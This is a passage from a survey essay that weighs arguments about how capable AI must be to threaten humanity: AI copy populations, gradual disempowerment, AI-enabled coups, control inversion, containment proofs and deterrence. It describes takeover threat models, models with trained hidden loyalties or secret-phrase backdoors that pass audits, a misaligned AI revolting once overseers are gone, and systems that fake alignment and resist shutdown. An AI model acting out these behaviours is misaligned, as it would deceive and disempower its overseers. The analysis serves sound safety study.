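Karnofsky claims that a fairly modest amount of secure property could house a huge population of AIs. His estimate of the computing power each copy needs allows a rough check. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so it could run at most ten copies. A hidden base with 100,000 copies would need 10,000 chips and seven megawatts, which a private data centre could supply. All 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide that, so most of the population would have to stay on machines that people own and can switch off. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same base could run 2.7 million copies after three years.

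Adding more minds also has diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a conservative estimate in which 100 times as many researchers working at once make research only about 30 times faster, because they duplicate each other's work. The world has about ten million researchers, so by the same formula, adding 300 million AI researchers would make research about 13 times faster, before counting delays from experiments.

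Those delays could be long. Amodei compares extra intelligence to extra pilots, who add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Cells grow at a fixed speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour could design much better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that overall progress can be fast even if a few fields barely move. This is a good reply about the speed of science in general, but a plan to defeat the world's armies can go no faster than its slowest necessary step, which might be building factories or testing a weapon.

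Some limits on peaceful research would constrain hostile AIs less. Amodei lists laws, safety trials and people's reluctance to change among the things that slow progress, but AIs trying to overthrow humanity would have no reason to respect the law. They might also steal or subvert existing weapons instead of building their own.

### How good and how numerous the copies must be

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require any single copy to outperform the best humans at anything, but the copies as a group must be superior to everyone who resists them, including any AIs that stay loyal to people. He imagines copies with the skills of unusually well-paid people, including scientists, software engineers and traders, so "human-level" here means well above average. A single model with all those skills would already be more versatile than any person.

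The copies need to be good at the work people do through a computer, especially research, planning, persuasion and hacking. Robots or human helpers can do the physical work. Sotala asks only whether an AI could cause a catastrophe, so he would require fewer skills, perhaps only one if the world is poorly defended against that skill.

Karnofsky measures the AIs' advantage over humans by their population and resources rather than their intelligence. He thinks a population of human-like AIs roughly the size of humanity's would be enough to threaten civilization, but he gives no exact figure. Where the copies run also matters, since 100,000 on machines that people cannot reach may be more useful in a conflict than 300 million on machines within reach. The capability threshold therefore depends on how many copies are running, what they control and whether they cooperate, so developers cannot find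 it by testing a single copy's intelligence.

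## Kulveit and co-authors' argument from gradual loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI outwits anybody or plans a takeover, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires AI copies to cooperate in a plot against people. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over jobs and decisions to AI one at a time, often for sensible reasons, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. If this loss of influence became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

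### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. A company has to pay workers to make its goods, and a ruler who wants to break up a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. If AI replaces the workers and soldiers, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases also count for less.

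Most people live on wages, and what they buy shapes what companies produce. As AI takes over jobs, wages become a smaller part of total income and companies have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even if they get richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs such as food.

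Culture has had its own safeguard because ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children therefore tended to die out. AI systems that write, make music and keep people company could sustain such a belief however badly its followers fared.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives citizens some bargaining power even where they can't vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and needs little from its population.

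Companies that profit from AI would spend some of the profits on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, and looser rules would make them richer still. This would make it harder for people to use one sphere to protect another, for instance by passing laws that keep humans in important jobs. A firm or country that held back from using AI would also lose ground to those that didn't.

### A state that needs its workers less

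A hypothetical country has a national income of 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from property and businesses. Its government taxes wages at 30 percent and other income at 20 percent, and never changes the rates. Over twenty years, AI makes the economy four times larger while wages fall.

| | Wages | Other income | Tax from wages | Total revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
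| At the start | 60 | 40 | 18 | 26 | 69% |
| After ten years | 30 | 170 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| After twenty years | 10 | 390 | 3 | 81 | 4% |

Suppose the government can spend 1 on a training scheme that raises wages by 10 percent. At the start, the scheme brings in 1.8 in extra tax, so even a selfish government would pay for it. After ten years it brings in 0.9, and after twenty years 0.3. A government that still wanted to help its workers could easily afford the scheme, because its revenue has tripled, but it would no longer have a financial reason to fund it.

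How much this matters depends on what else holds governments accountable. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes the argument as a whole but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial to it. The tax example is stronger for countries where citizens have little protection other than their usefulness to the state.

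### Relative cost as the threshold

The danger begins when institutions have what Kulveit and colleagues call "more competitive machine alternatives" to people in almost all the roles society needs filled. A machine can be more competitive than a person even if its work is less valuable, as long as it is enough cheaper. If a translator does $300 worth of work a day for $250, and an AI does $200 worth for $5, an employer makes $50 from the translator and $195 from the AI.

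So the threshold depends on relative cost, and the same AI can fall on either side of it. On Karnofsky's assumptions, one H100 chip could run ten copies of a human-level AI. If the chip costs $2 an hour to rent, each copy costs 20 cents an hour, and people competing with it for work could not expect to earn much more. If each copy needed a thousand times the computing power, it would cost $200 an hour and most people would keep their jobs. While machines are scarce, people can find work even if machines are better at everything because, as economists often point out, it pays to use the machines where their lead is largest. But that doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on.

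Speed matters as well as price. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions coming to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. If software can settle a question in seconds, a committee that needs a week looks wasteful, and managers may abolish it without wishing anyone harm.

An AI's ability alone is also a poor guide to who loses influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person in a simple grid world while another stands by. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Letting the assistant intervene directly raised the rate to the top of that range when it worked out the user's goal and pursued it, but lowered the rate to the bottom when it tried to increase the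 user's power to act. The simulations are far simpler than an economy, but the result counts against assuming that each gain in capability takes people further towards disempowerment. Tests of capability could therefore miss the danger. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the leading developers' tests as built around sudden loss of control, among other risks, but not gradual loss.

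### Earlier versions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He argued that trial and error makes AI very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at achieving what they want, such as preventing crime. People would notice some of the failures and improve the measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to do this without more AI, trained on further measures. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers only made them believe that their money was having an effect. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

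He called this "going out with a whimper", and it does not require power-seeking AI. The second part of the same post, "going out with a bang", describes a scenario in which some systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. During a war or some other crisis they stop cooperating, and the failures spread faster than people can respond.

In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch shifted attention from AI systems to the competition between their owners. "Multipolar" means there are several powerful actors rather than one. In his main story, companies buy software that automates management. Companies that don't buy it fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web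 supplies people with cheap goods for years, so nobody can prove in court that it has harmed them. It eventually uses up or destroys the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or shutting down a single company's AI would achieve little, because competitors would take its place.

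The usual terms for the broader contrast come from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024). A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or irreversible decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, lost jobs and violated rights, and involves no superintelligence.

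Kulveit and colleagues describe an accumulative process that differs somewhat from the one she defines. In her account, society becomes fragile and collapses, whereas in theirs it might run more efficiently than ever while doing less and less for people. A government could therefore make its power grids and banks much more resilient, as her account recommends, without reducing the risk of gradual disempowerment.

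### Would people with loyal AIs correct course?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, that even if nobody earns wages, somebody will still own the machines. Owners could have very capable AIs invest for them, and governments could tax the proceeds and share them out. He accepts that wealth might become extremely concentrated, but argues that if a few rich people ran the world, not all humans would be disempowered.

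Kulveit replied in the comments that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, an execution and a deposition, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. A co-author gave a stronger reply, pointing out that a worker robbed of their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People who live entirely on property or benefits therefore depend much more on the state's continued protection than workers do.

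Ownership also preserves people's influence only if their wealth keeps pace with that of institutions they don't control. Suppose people hold 99 percent of all wealth and it grows by 5 percent a year, while institutions no longer accountable to anyone hold 1 percent and theirs grows by 20 percent. After about 34 years the institutions hold more wealth than people do, even though people are more than five times richer than when they started. Davidson would answer that people can hire equally good AIs and earn the same returns. Something else would then have to explain the difference in growth rates, such as AIs that fail their owners, or owners who spend their returns while the institutions reinvest theirs.

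Davidson also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if their AIs were loyal and honest. There are few of them, and their advisers would warn them. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. (A deliberate seizure of power by such people is a separate danger.)

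Kulveit's side answers that governments will probably make their AIs loyal to the institution rather than to whoever holds office, so officials may end up approving decisions they don't shape. It also argues that a loyal adviser can't remove a conflict between its client's interests and everyone else's. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve such problems.

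An invented example shows why. A hundred countries can each hand over another part of government to AI. Each handover gives that country a benefit of 5 but does 0.1 of harm to every country, itself included, through lost human influence. Each country comes out 4.9 ahead by automating, whatever the others do, yet if all hundred automate, each gains 5 and loses 10. An honest adviser would tell its client to automate, and would also recommend a treaty. Davidson expects treaties to be feasible because only a few states and companies matter. But when he tried to build the best case against his own view, he found that one country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of a rival's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the rival has good reason to refuse.

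Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. People would see the problems developing, and millions of AIs could work on better alignment. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades, since it would either help to fix the flaw or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the older kind of AI risk. His argument assumes that people can still recognise the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, focusing on users who come away with distorted beliefs or with value judgements that aren't their own. If people working with AIs that have this effect outcompete people working alone, more and more important work will drift away from human values.

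Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological version of the objection. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow things down, such as protest, organised opposition and changes of attitude. This is a fair criticism of how smooth they make the decline look, but it doesn't show that resistance would work, and Jedlička himself expects serious social conflict rather than a safe outcome. Christiano had also allowed for resistance, but he expected popular demands for reform to be poorly directed, and countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

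Workers have the most leverage before machines replace them, when the harm is also hardest to see. Davidson's advice to leave most of the problem until it appears is reasonable only if people will still have enough leverage then to address it.

### Does permanence bring superintelligence back?

As long as people could still take back control by agreeing to do so, their disempowerment would be reversible and not yet an existential catastrophe. Carl Shulman made a related point in a comment on *What failure looks like*. He argued that by the stage Christiano describes, every effective army would be robotic, so humanity could not win a conflict, although readers had taken the scenarios to involve no robot armies. Critch's production web is likewise "well-defended" by the time people try to stop it.

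People might also be unable to go back because they depend on the machines. No modern city could give up electricity, for example, even though the grid has no intelligence. Such dependence could last for decades without any superior force to maintain it. But it explains less convincingly why people would never recover, because they could spend those decades building alternatives, and AIs that were merely doing their jobs could help. The loss would be permanent only if something defeated every attempt at recovery or a disaster left nobody to make one.

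The first of these is a comparison with humanity as a whole, as in Bostrom's argument. An economy of AIs able to hold off organised human resistance indefinitely would come close to what he called a collective superintelligence, and if it already did most of the world's research, it might well become one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't need superintelligence to explain how people lose influence, but they probably need something like it to explain why people never regain that influence, unless humanity dies out first. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive can still expect a long period in which ordinary people have much less influence.

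That period might not count as existential. Cappelen and colleagues exclude a loss of political control that leaves private life largely free, and relative disempowerment could look like that for a long time. Mowshowitz also warns that other AI disasters could come earlier and faster, cutting the gradual one short.

### How cheap and how versatile the AI must be

In the early stages, an AI has to compete only with the person who would otherwise fill a given role, who is seldom the best in the field. It can even do the work less well, provided it is cheap or fast enough. In these respects, Kulveit and colleagues set a lower threshold for AI capability than Bostrom, Carlsmith or Karnofsky.

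Kulveit and co-authors' argument requires AI to have a wider range of abilities than Carlsmith's does. Carlsmith's systems can be dangerous with a few skills that bring power, but people keep their influence as long as the economy or the state needs them in some role. If AI did nine-tenths of all work and only humans could do the rest, that work might become very well paid, and the people doing it could go on strike. AI therefore has to replace people in almost every role, including physical work, policing and war, which requires capable robots as well as software. Different systems can fill different roles, so no single system has to be generally intelligent. How soon they could fill all these roles depends partly on how quickly institutions adopt systems that already work.

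## The dispute over whether one operator could control a superintelligence

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence together, and worries more about a few people taking it all. He set out that danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which assumes that AI would obey its operator. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that no operator could control a superintelligence, and that whoever built one would soon lose power to it. The two reports look incompatible. A reader asked in a forum thread, *Help clear something up for me*, how an AI could be superintelligent and also stay under the control of people who might misuse it.

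### Seizing power with AI that obeys

Anyone who wants to seize power in a country needs help from people who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection, because AI soldiers and officials that work exactly as their operator intends might carry out orders that human ones would reject.

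One way a head of government or a general could take control of a state is by replacing soldiers, police officers and officials with AI systems that take orders only from him. The systems would have to work well enough for the state to run without anyone who might refuse orders, but they wouldn't have to be better than the people they replace. This would take robots or drones as well as software. The leader would also need the authority to install the systems, so this route is mostly open to people who already hold high office.

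Someone inside an AI company would be well placed to give a system a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. An army that trusts the safety tests could then buy it. A few military units equipped with the system might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on to later models. The system must behave normally under inspection and recognise the moment to act, so it has to be better at hiding its loyalty than the auditors are at finding it. A cruder system that changed sides on receiving a secret phrase would need much less ability, but the plotter would have to get the phrase to the right machines at the right time.

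A coup through exclusive access requires the most capable AI. In this scenario, a few people in a company or government control systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, while everyone else has something weaker. They use this advantage to gather power until they can stage a coup. Their lead over opponents, including the opponents' AI, matters more than their systems' absolute ability, because a system that would have been overwhelming a year earlier may be no use once everyone has it.

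Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to their best models, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by AI. It proposes spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. If Aguirre is right, though, wide access to the most capable systems would create more places where control could fail.

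A coup in one country could become an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers extended their power over the rest of the world and nobody could ever remove them. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, when soldiers changed sides and when foreign armies invaded. An AI workforce rules out mutiny, but the ruler's death could still end the regime unless he leaves AI in charge of enforcing his wishes, and foreign armies could still overthrow it unless he has something close to a decisive strategic advantage. AI of roughly human level may therefore be enough for a tyranny, but a permanent, worldwide one requires much more.

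### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

The worry that an AI's owner might end up serving it is older than either report. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier writer who thought the military might control an ultra-intelligent machine but warned that "the servant can become the master".

Aguirre counts an AI as under meaningful human control only if people can understand what it is doing, change its goals, keep its behaviour within limits, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The word "meaningful" excludes control that is only nominal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly argues that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have lost it.

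In Aguirre's main analogy, a human chief executive runs a rapidly growing company but experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate everyone else does. A conversation that lasts ten minutes for her takes her staff a full working day. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the office. Suppose the company faces 100 decisions a day that deserve her attention, and she can settle each in ten minutes of her time. Then 5,000 decisions come up during each of her days, and in eight hours of work she settles 48, or about 1 percent. Her staff have to choose which ones she sees and write the summaries she relies on.

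Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy quite persuasive and describes what would follow. Even if nobody in the company wanted the executive gone, well-meaning staff would work around her because she is hardly ever available, and they would move more and more authority to people who can act in time. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same process across a whole society. In the analogy, a difference in speed is enough to produce it inside one firm.

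The staff in the analogy are no cleverer than their boss, whereas a superintelligence would also reason in ways its operator couldn't follow. Control theory, from which Aguirre draws some of his support, describes this problem with the law of requisite variety. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law in the 1950s. It states that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. If a system can get into 1,000 such situations and its operator has only ten different orders to give, at least 100 different outcomes remain possible. But an operator may not care about most of those differences. A driver can steer a car without directing each piston because engineers have already designed the pistons to work as drivers want. Someone would likewise have to make a superintelligence handle the details as its operator wants,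 which requires alignment as well as control.

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. People control a system if they can make it do something or stop doing it, while an aligned system does what is good for them, or what they want, whether or not they could make it. He argues that people would lose if they tried to control a superintelligence against its own goals. Perfect alignment would remove that conflict, but the gap in speed and complexity between people and the system would still make control impossible or meaningless.

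He also argues that competition would lead people to gradually give up whatever control was possible, so a machine would not have to take it. Suppose a project takes 50 days of work at human speed and needs ten approvals, each of which keeps everyone waiting for a day. Skipping the approvals would save ten days out of 60. If AI does the same work 50 times faster, the project takes 11 days with approvals and one day without. The approvals, which added a fifth to the project's length at human speed, now make it eleven times as long, so a firm that keeps them will lose to one that doesn't. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes AI developers as already in this position, since each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others.

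AI operators have a great advantage over the slow executive because they can pause a system between tasks and take a month to read its last answer. A reply in *Help clear something up for me* imagines a superintelligence that only answers questions and otherwise does nothing. Such a system might stay under control, though how much its operator would give up by limiting it this way depends on what competitors are doing. But the same reply points out that any agent who used it would in effect become a superintelligence with agency. If that agent is a person with bad intentions, the risk of a coup remains.

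Pausing also helps only if people can tell when to pause. Aguirre points to current systems that strategically deceive people, pretend to be aligned and resist shutdown.

### Do the less intelligent ever control the more intelligent?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, often argues that there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he usually gives is a baby, whose cries can control its mother.

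The example of a baby controlling its mother gives little support to the idea that an operator could control a superintelligence. A mother gets up at night because she cares about her child, and the baby could not make her do so if she didn't. In Aguirre's terms, this is alignment rather than control. Hinton's generalisation that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones also rests mostly on people and animals, and animals did not design the people who control them. Developers choose what an AI trains on, and they can copy it, alter it and test it in invented situations. Nobody has tried these methods on a system far more intelligent than its makers, so the precedents Hinton appeals to are unfavourable but few.

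Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, thinks it is arguably wrong to claim that people cannot control something more capable than themselves, because they exert some control over states and large corporations, which can do things no individual could. He notes that this comparison has limits, since people restrain such bodies by setting similarly powerful ones against them, as when the European Union passes laws that bind social media companies. He suggests doing the same with AI through a method called debate, in which two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge and each has a reason to expose the other's lies. This works only if lies are easier to refute than to get past the judge, and Bowkis accepts that a person might be unable to judge a debate between sufficiently capable models.

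States and firms are also easier to restrain than an AI would be, because the people in them think at human speed and can resign, strike or talk to a journalist. An operator who followed Bowkis's advice would need several capable systems that did not collude. Someone planning a coup needs to avoid independent checks on the AI, because they would restrain him too.

Economists study a more ordinary version of the problem under the name of principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and has different interests. Suppose a project is worth $100,000 if it succeeds. It has a 90 percent chance if the manager works hard, at a personal cost of $8,000, and a 50 percent chance otherwise. The owner sees only the result and pays a bonus *b* for success. The manager works hard if

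0.9b − 8,000 ≥ 0.5b

so *b* must be at least $20,000. On average the owner pays $18,000 for effort that cost the manager $8,000, and economists call the extra $10,000 an agency rent. The owner still keeps $72,000 on average, compared with $50,000 if she offers no bonus and the manager takes it easy.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used the economic literature on principal-agent problems to answer Christiano's *What failure looks like*. People often hire agents who are cleverer or better informed than they are. The agents collect rents, but the people who hire them usually still benefit. Hanson argued that economists' models give no reason to expect the principals' losses to become catastrophic as agents get smarter.

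Alexis Carlier and Davidson replied in 2020 that the models provide little evidence about this case either way. The agent in a typical model has one particular advantage, such as private information about effort, and isn't more intelligent in general. The models also assume that somebody will enforce the contract. In the example, if an idle manager learns to fake success, so that the project appears to succeed 80 percent of the time, the bonus needed to make hard work worthwhile rises to $80,000. The owner would keep only $18,000 on average and does better to offer no bonus at all. But she can't lose more than the project, because the courts would stop the manager from taking the company. An AI that could overpower the courts wouldn't be limited in this way. Hanson's argument is therefore good evidence about clever AIs in a world that can still enforce its rules, but very weak evidence about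 an AI that could take over.

An AI that built a more capable AI would face the same problem. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that wants paperclips and must decide whether to switch on another AI that is better at accumulating power. The new AI would put every resource into gaining more power and none into paperclips, so the first AI would leave it off if it understood this. This creates some tension within Aguirre's case, because he also expects a fast transition from AGI to superintelligence through several kinds of self-improvement. If the less capable can never control the more capable, an AI with its own goals has a reason not to build a more capable successor. The transition could still be fast if the AI knew how to give its successor the same goals, or if operators in a race ordered it to build one anyway.

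### The halting problem and containment

Aguirre also relies on results from computer science. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that nobody can write a program guaranteed to contain a superintelligence. They used a proof by reduction, showing that a solution to the containment problem would also solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

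Turing's halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always got this right. It could then be used to write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if that program would stop and stopping if it would run forever. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so no such checker can exist.

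Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a different checker, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether program *R* will harm humans when it runs on input *D*. They construct a program called HaltHarm, which works on any program *T* and input *I*:

1. Run *T* on *I* in isolation from the outside world, where it can't harm anyone.
2. If *T* stops, carry out an action that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if *T* stops. Therefore

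Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I

and the harm checker would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since nothing can do that, there is no harm checker. A perfect containment program would have to block a machine when it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise, so it would need the harm checker and can't exist either. Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program whatsoever, which is meant to stop anyone from escaping the theorem by considering only easy cases.

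The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program. A particular program may still be easy to check, and Yampolskiy, himself a sceptic about controlling AI, notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the busy beaver, the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify every busy beaver, but particular cases can be settled. When they wrote, there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases and confirmed the existing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

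Safety engineers could also err on the side of caution by running only programs they have proved safe and rejecting all others, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, like those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it isn't part of the theorem. Aguirre concedes that people might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable gradually, but he thinks companies would have to reverse almost completely how they now work.

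Real computers also have finite memory. Without outside input, a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle one can find out which by waiting. But even 300 bits of memory allow 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The amount of computation required prevents anyone from checking a real machine this way, though careful design can sometimes reduce it.

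For the question of how capable an AI must be, the proof's biggest limitation is that it does not depend on the AI's intelligence. HaltHarm needs only a few lines of code and a harmful action to carry out. The same reasoning applies to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence that learns and adapts. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what such a system could do and does not depend on Turing's proof.

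### Why a rival would fear both outcomes

A state may have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the training-data company Scale AI. As the AI Safety Newsletter summarises their argument, if a state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals face domination, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would probably lose control if it let AI systems improve each other at full speed.

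They conclude that states would sabotage a rival's project before it got that far, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the means as cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on them and their power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while another turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

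Some made-up values show how differently the dispute over control affects the two sides. Let *q* be the probability that the builder keeps control.

| | No superintelligence | Builder keeps control | Builder loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the builder | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Value to the rival | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The builder gains by going ahead if 100*q* is more than 50, so its decision depends entirely on whether control is more likely than not. The rival has a strong reason to sabotage the project whether or not control is likely, because it can expect only 10*q* if the project goes ahead, which is never more than 10. Suppose sabotage either restores the present situation or starts a war that leaves the rival with nothing. The rival then does better by sabotaging the project unless the chance of war is above 82 percent when *q* = 0.9, or above 98 percent when *q* = 0.1.

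The builder could try to calm its rival by promising to share the benefits. If the rival believed the promise and valued a controlled superintelligence at 40 instead of 10, it would accept at most a 28 percent chance of war at *q* = 0.9, but it would still accept up to 92 percent at *q* = 0.1. A promise about how the builder will use a superintelligence doesn't reassure a rival that expects the builder to lose control of it. If Aguirre is right, such promises are therefore worth little. A builder who believed him would also have no reason to race, because winning would be worth little too.

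This form of deterrence depends more on beliefs about superintelligence than on superintelligence itself. A state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly expected a breakthrough there. It might also wait too long, since nobody knows how to recognise the last moment when sabotage would work. The threat of attack also does not deter a general from replacing his own soldiers with obedient machines of ordinary ability, because foreign powers need not feel threatened by that.

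### Where both reports could be right

Most of the apparent contradiction goes away once the two reports' claims apply to different levels of capability.

| What the AI can do | What its operator could gain | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers and officials | One state, through a loyal workforce | Probably the operator |
| Outperform the best experts at strategy, hacking and weapons | One state or several, through exclusive access | Uncertain |
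| Far exceed any human organisation in speed and understanding | Whatever the AI's goals lead it to provide | The AI |

An AI-enabled coup becomes possible in the first row, and Aguirre's argument is most convincing in the third. Between those cases, whether an operator could keep control of a capable system depends partly on what the system could do instead of serving the operator. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that classic arguments for AI risk assume AIs that could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI with fewer and riskier ways to take over has a more complicated choice, and serving its operator might be the best option.

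Staging a coup could change whether a misaligned AI serves or revolts. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who attempted one would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with the job and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. Suppose continued service gives a misaligned AI 30 percent as much value as complete power would, so it revolts only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. While human officers and engineers watch it, the chance is 10 percent, and it serves. The plotter then uses it to get rid of the officers and engineers, who could have stopped both him and the AI, and the chance rises to 60 percent.

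If the AI really is loyal, the plotter keeps what he has gained for as long as he can prevent the development of AI far beyond expert level. He would have to stop developing more capable systems and make sure that nobody abroad developed them either. How much time he has depends on how long AI takes to advance from expert level to far beyond it, and Aguirre expects this to take much less time than most people assume.

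A dictator might even do well in the situation the third row describes. An AI aligned with his wishes could give him everything he wanted while he understood almost none of what it did, much as a parent looks after an infant. He would not control it in Aguirre's sense, but everyone else would still live under a permanent dictatorship. So evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence is not evidence against this danger, and shows only that the danger depends on whose wishes developers manage to build into the AI.

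A plotter could use AI in a coup as a loyal workforce or rely on exclusive access to superior AI. A loyal AI workforce only has to be as good as the people it replaces at the skills that count, which are fighting, administration, persuasion, strategy and hacking. A plotter who relies on exclusive access needs AI that is better at these skills than the best experts and any AI on the other side, and that keeps its lead until the coup is over. Either approach has to provide enough capability to take a state, while an existential catastrophe would require enough to hold the world.

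Aguirre compares a superintelligence with its operator, including the operator's staff and tools. It must surpass them in speed, strategy and depth of thought, which covers most domains, and by enough that they can no longer follow or correct it. He illustrates this with a fiftyfold difference in speed but doesn't say at what point control ends. That point would come later for an operator with good tools or patient competitors. Escaping one company's control is also easier than defeating everyone. An AI might escape and then lose to the rest of the world, or win and treat people well, so the step from lost control to catastrophe still needs a further argument, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from indifference.

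## Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that capability is not power

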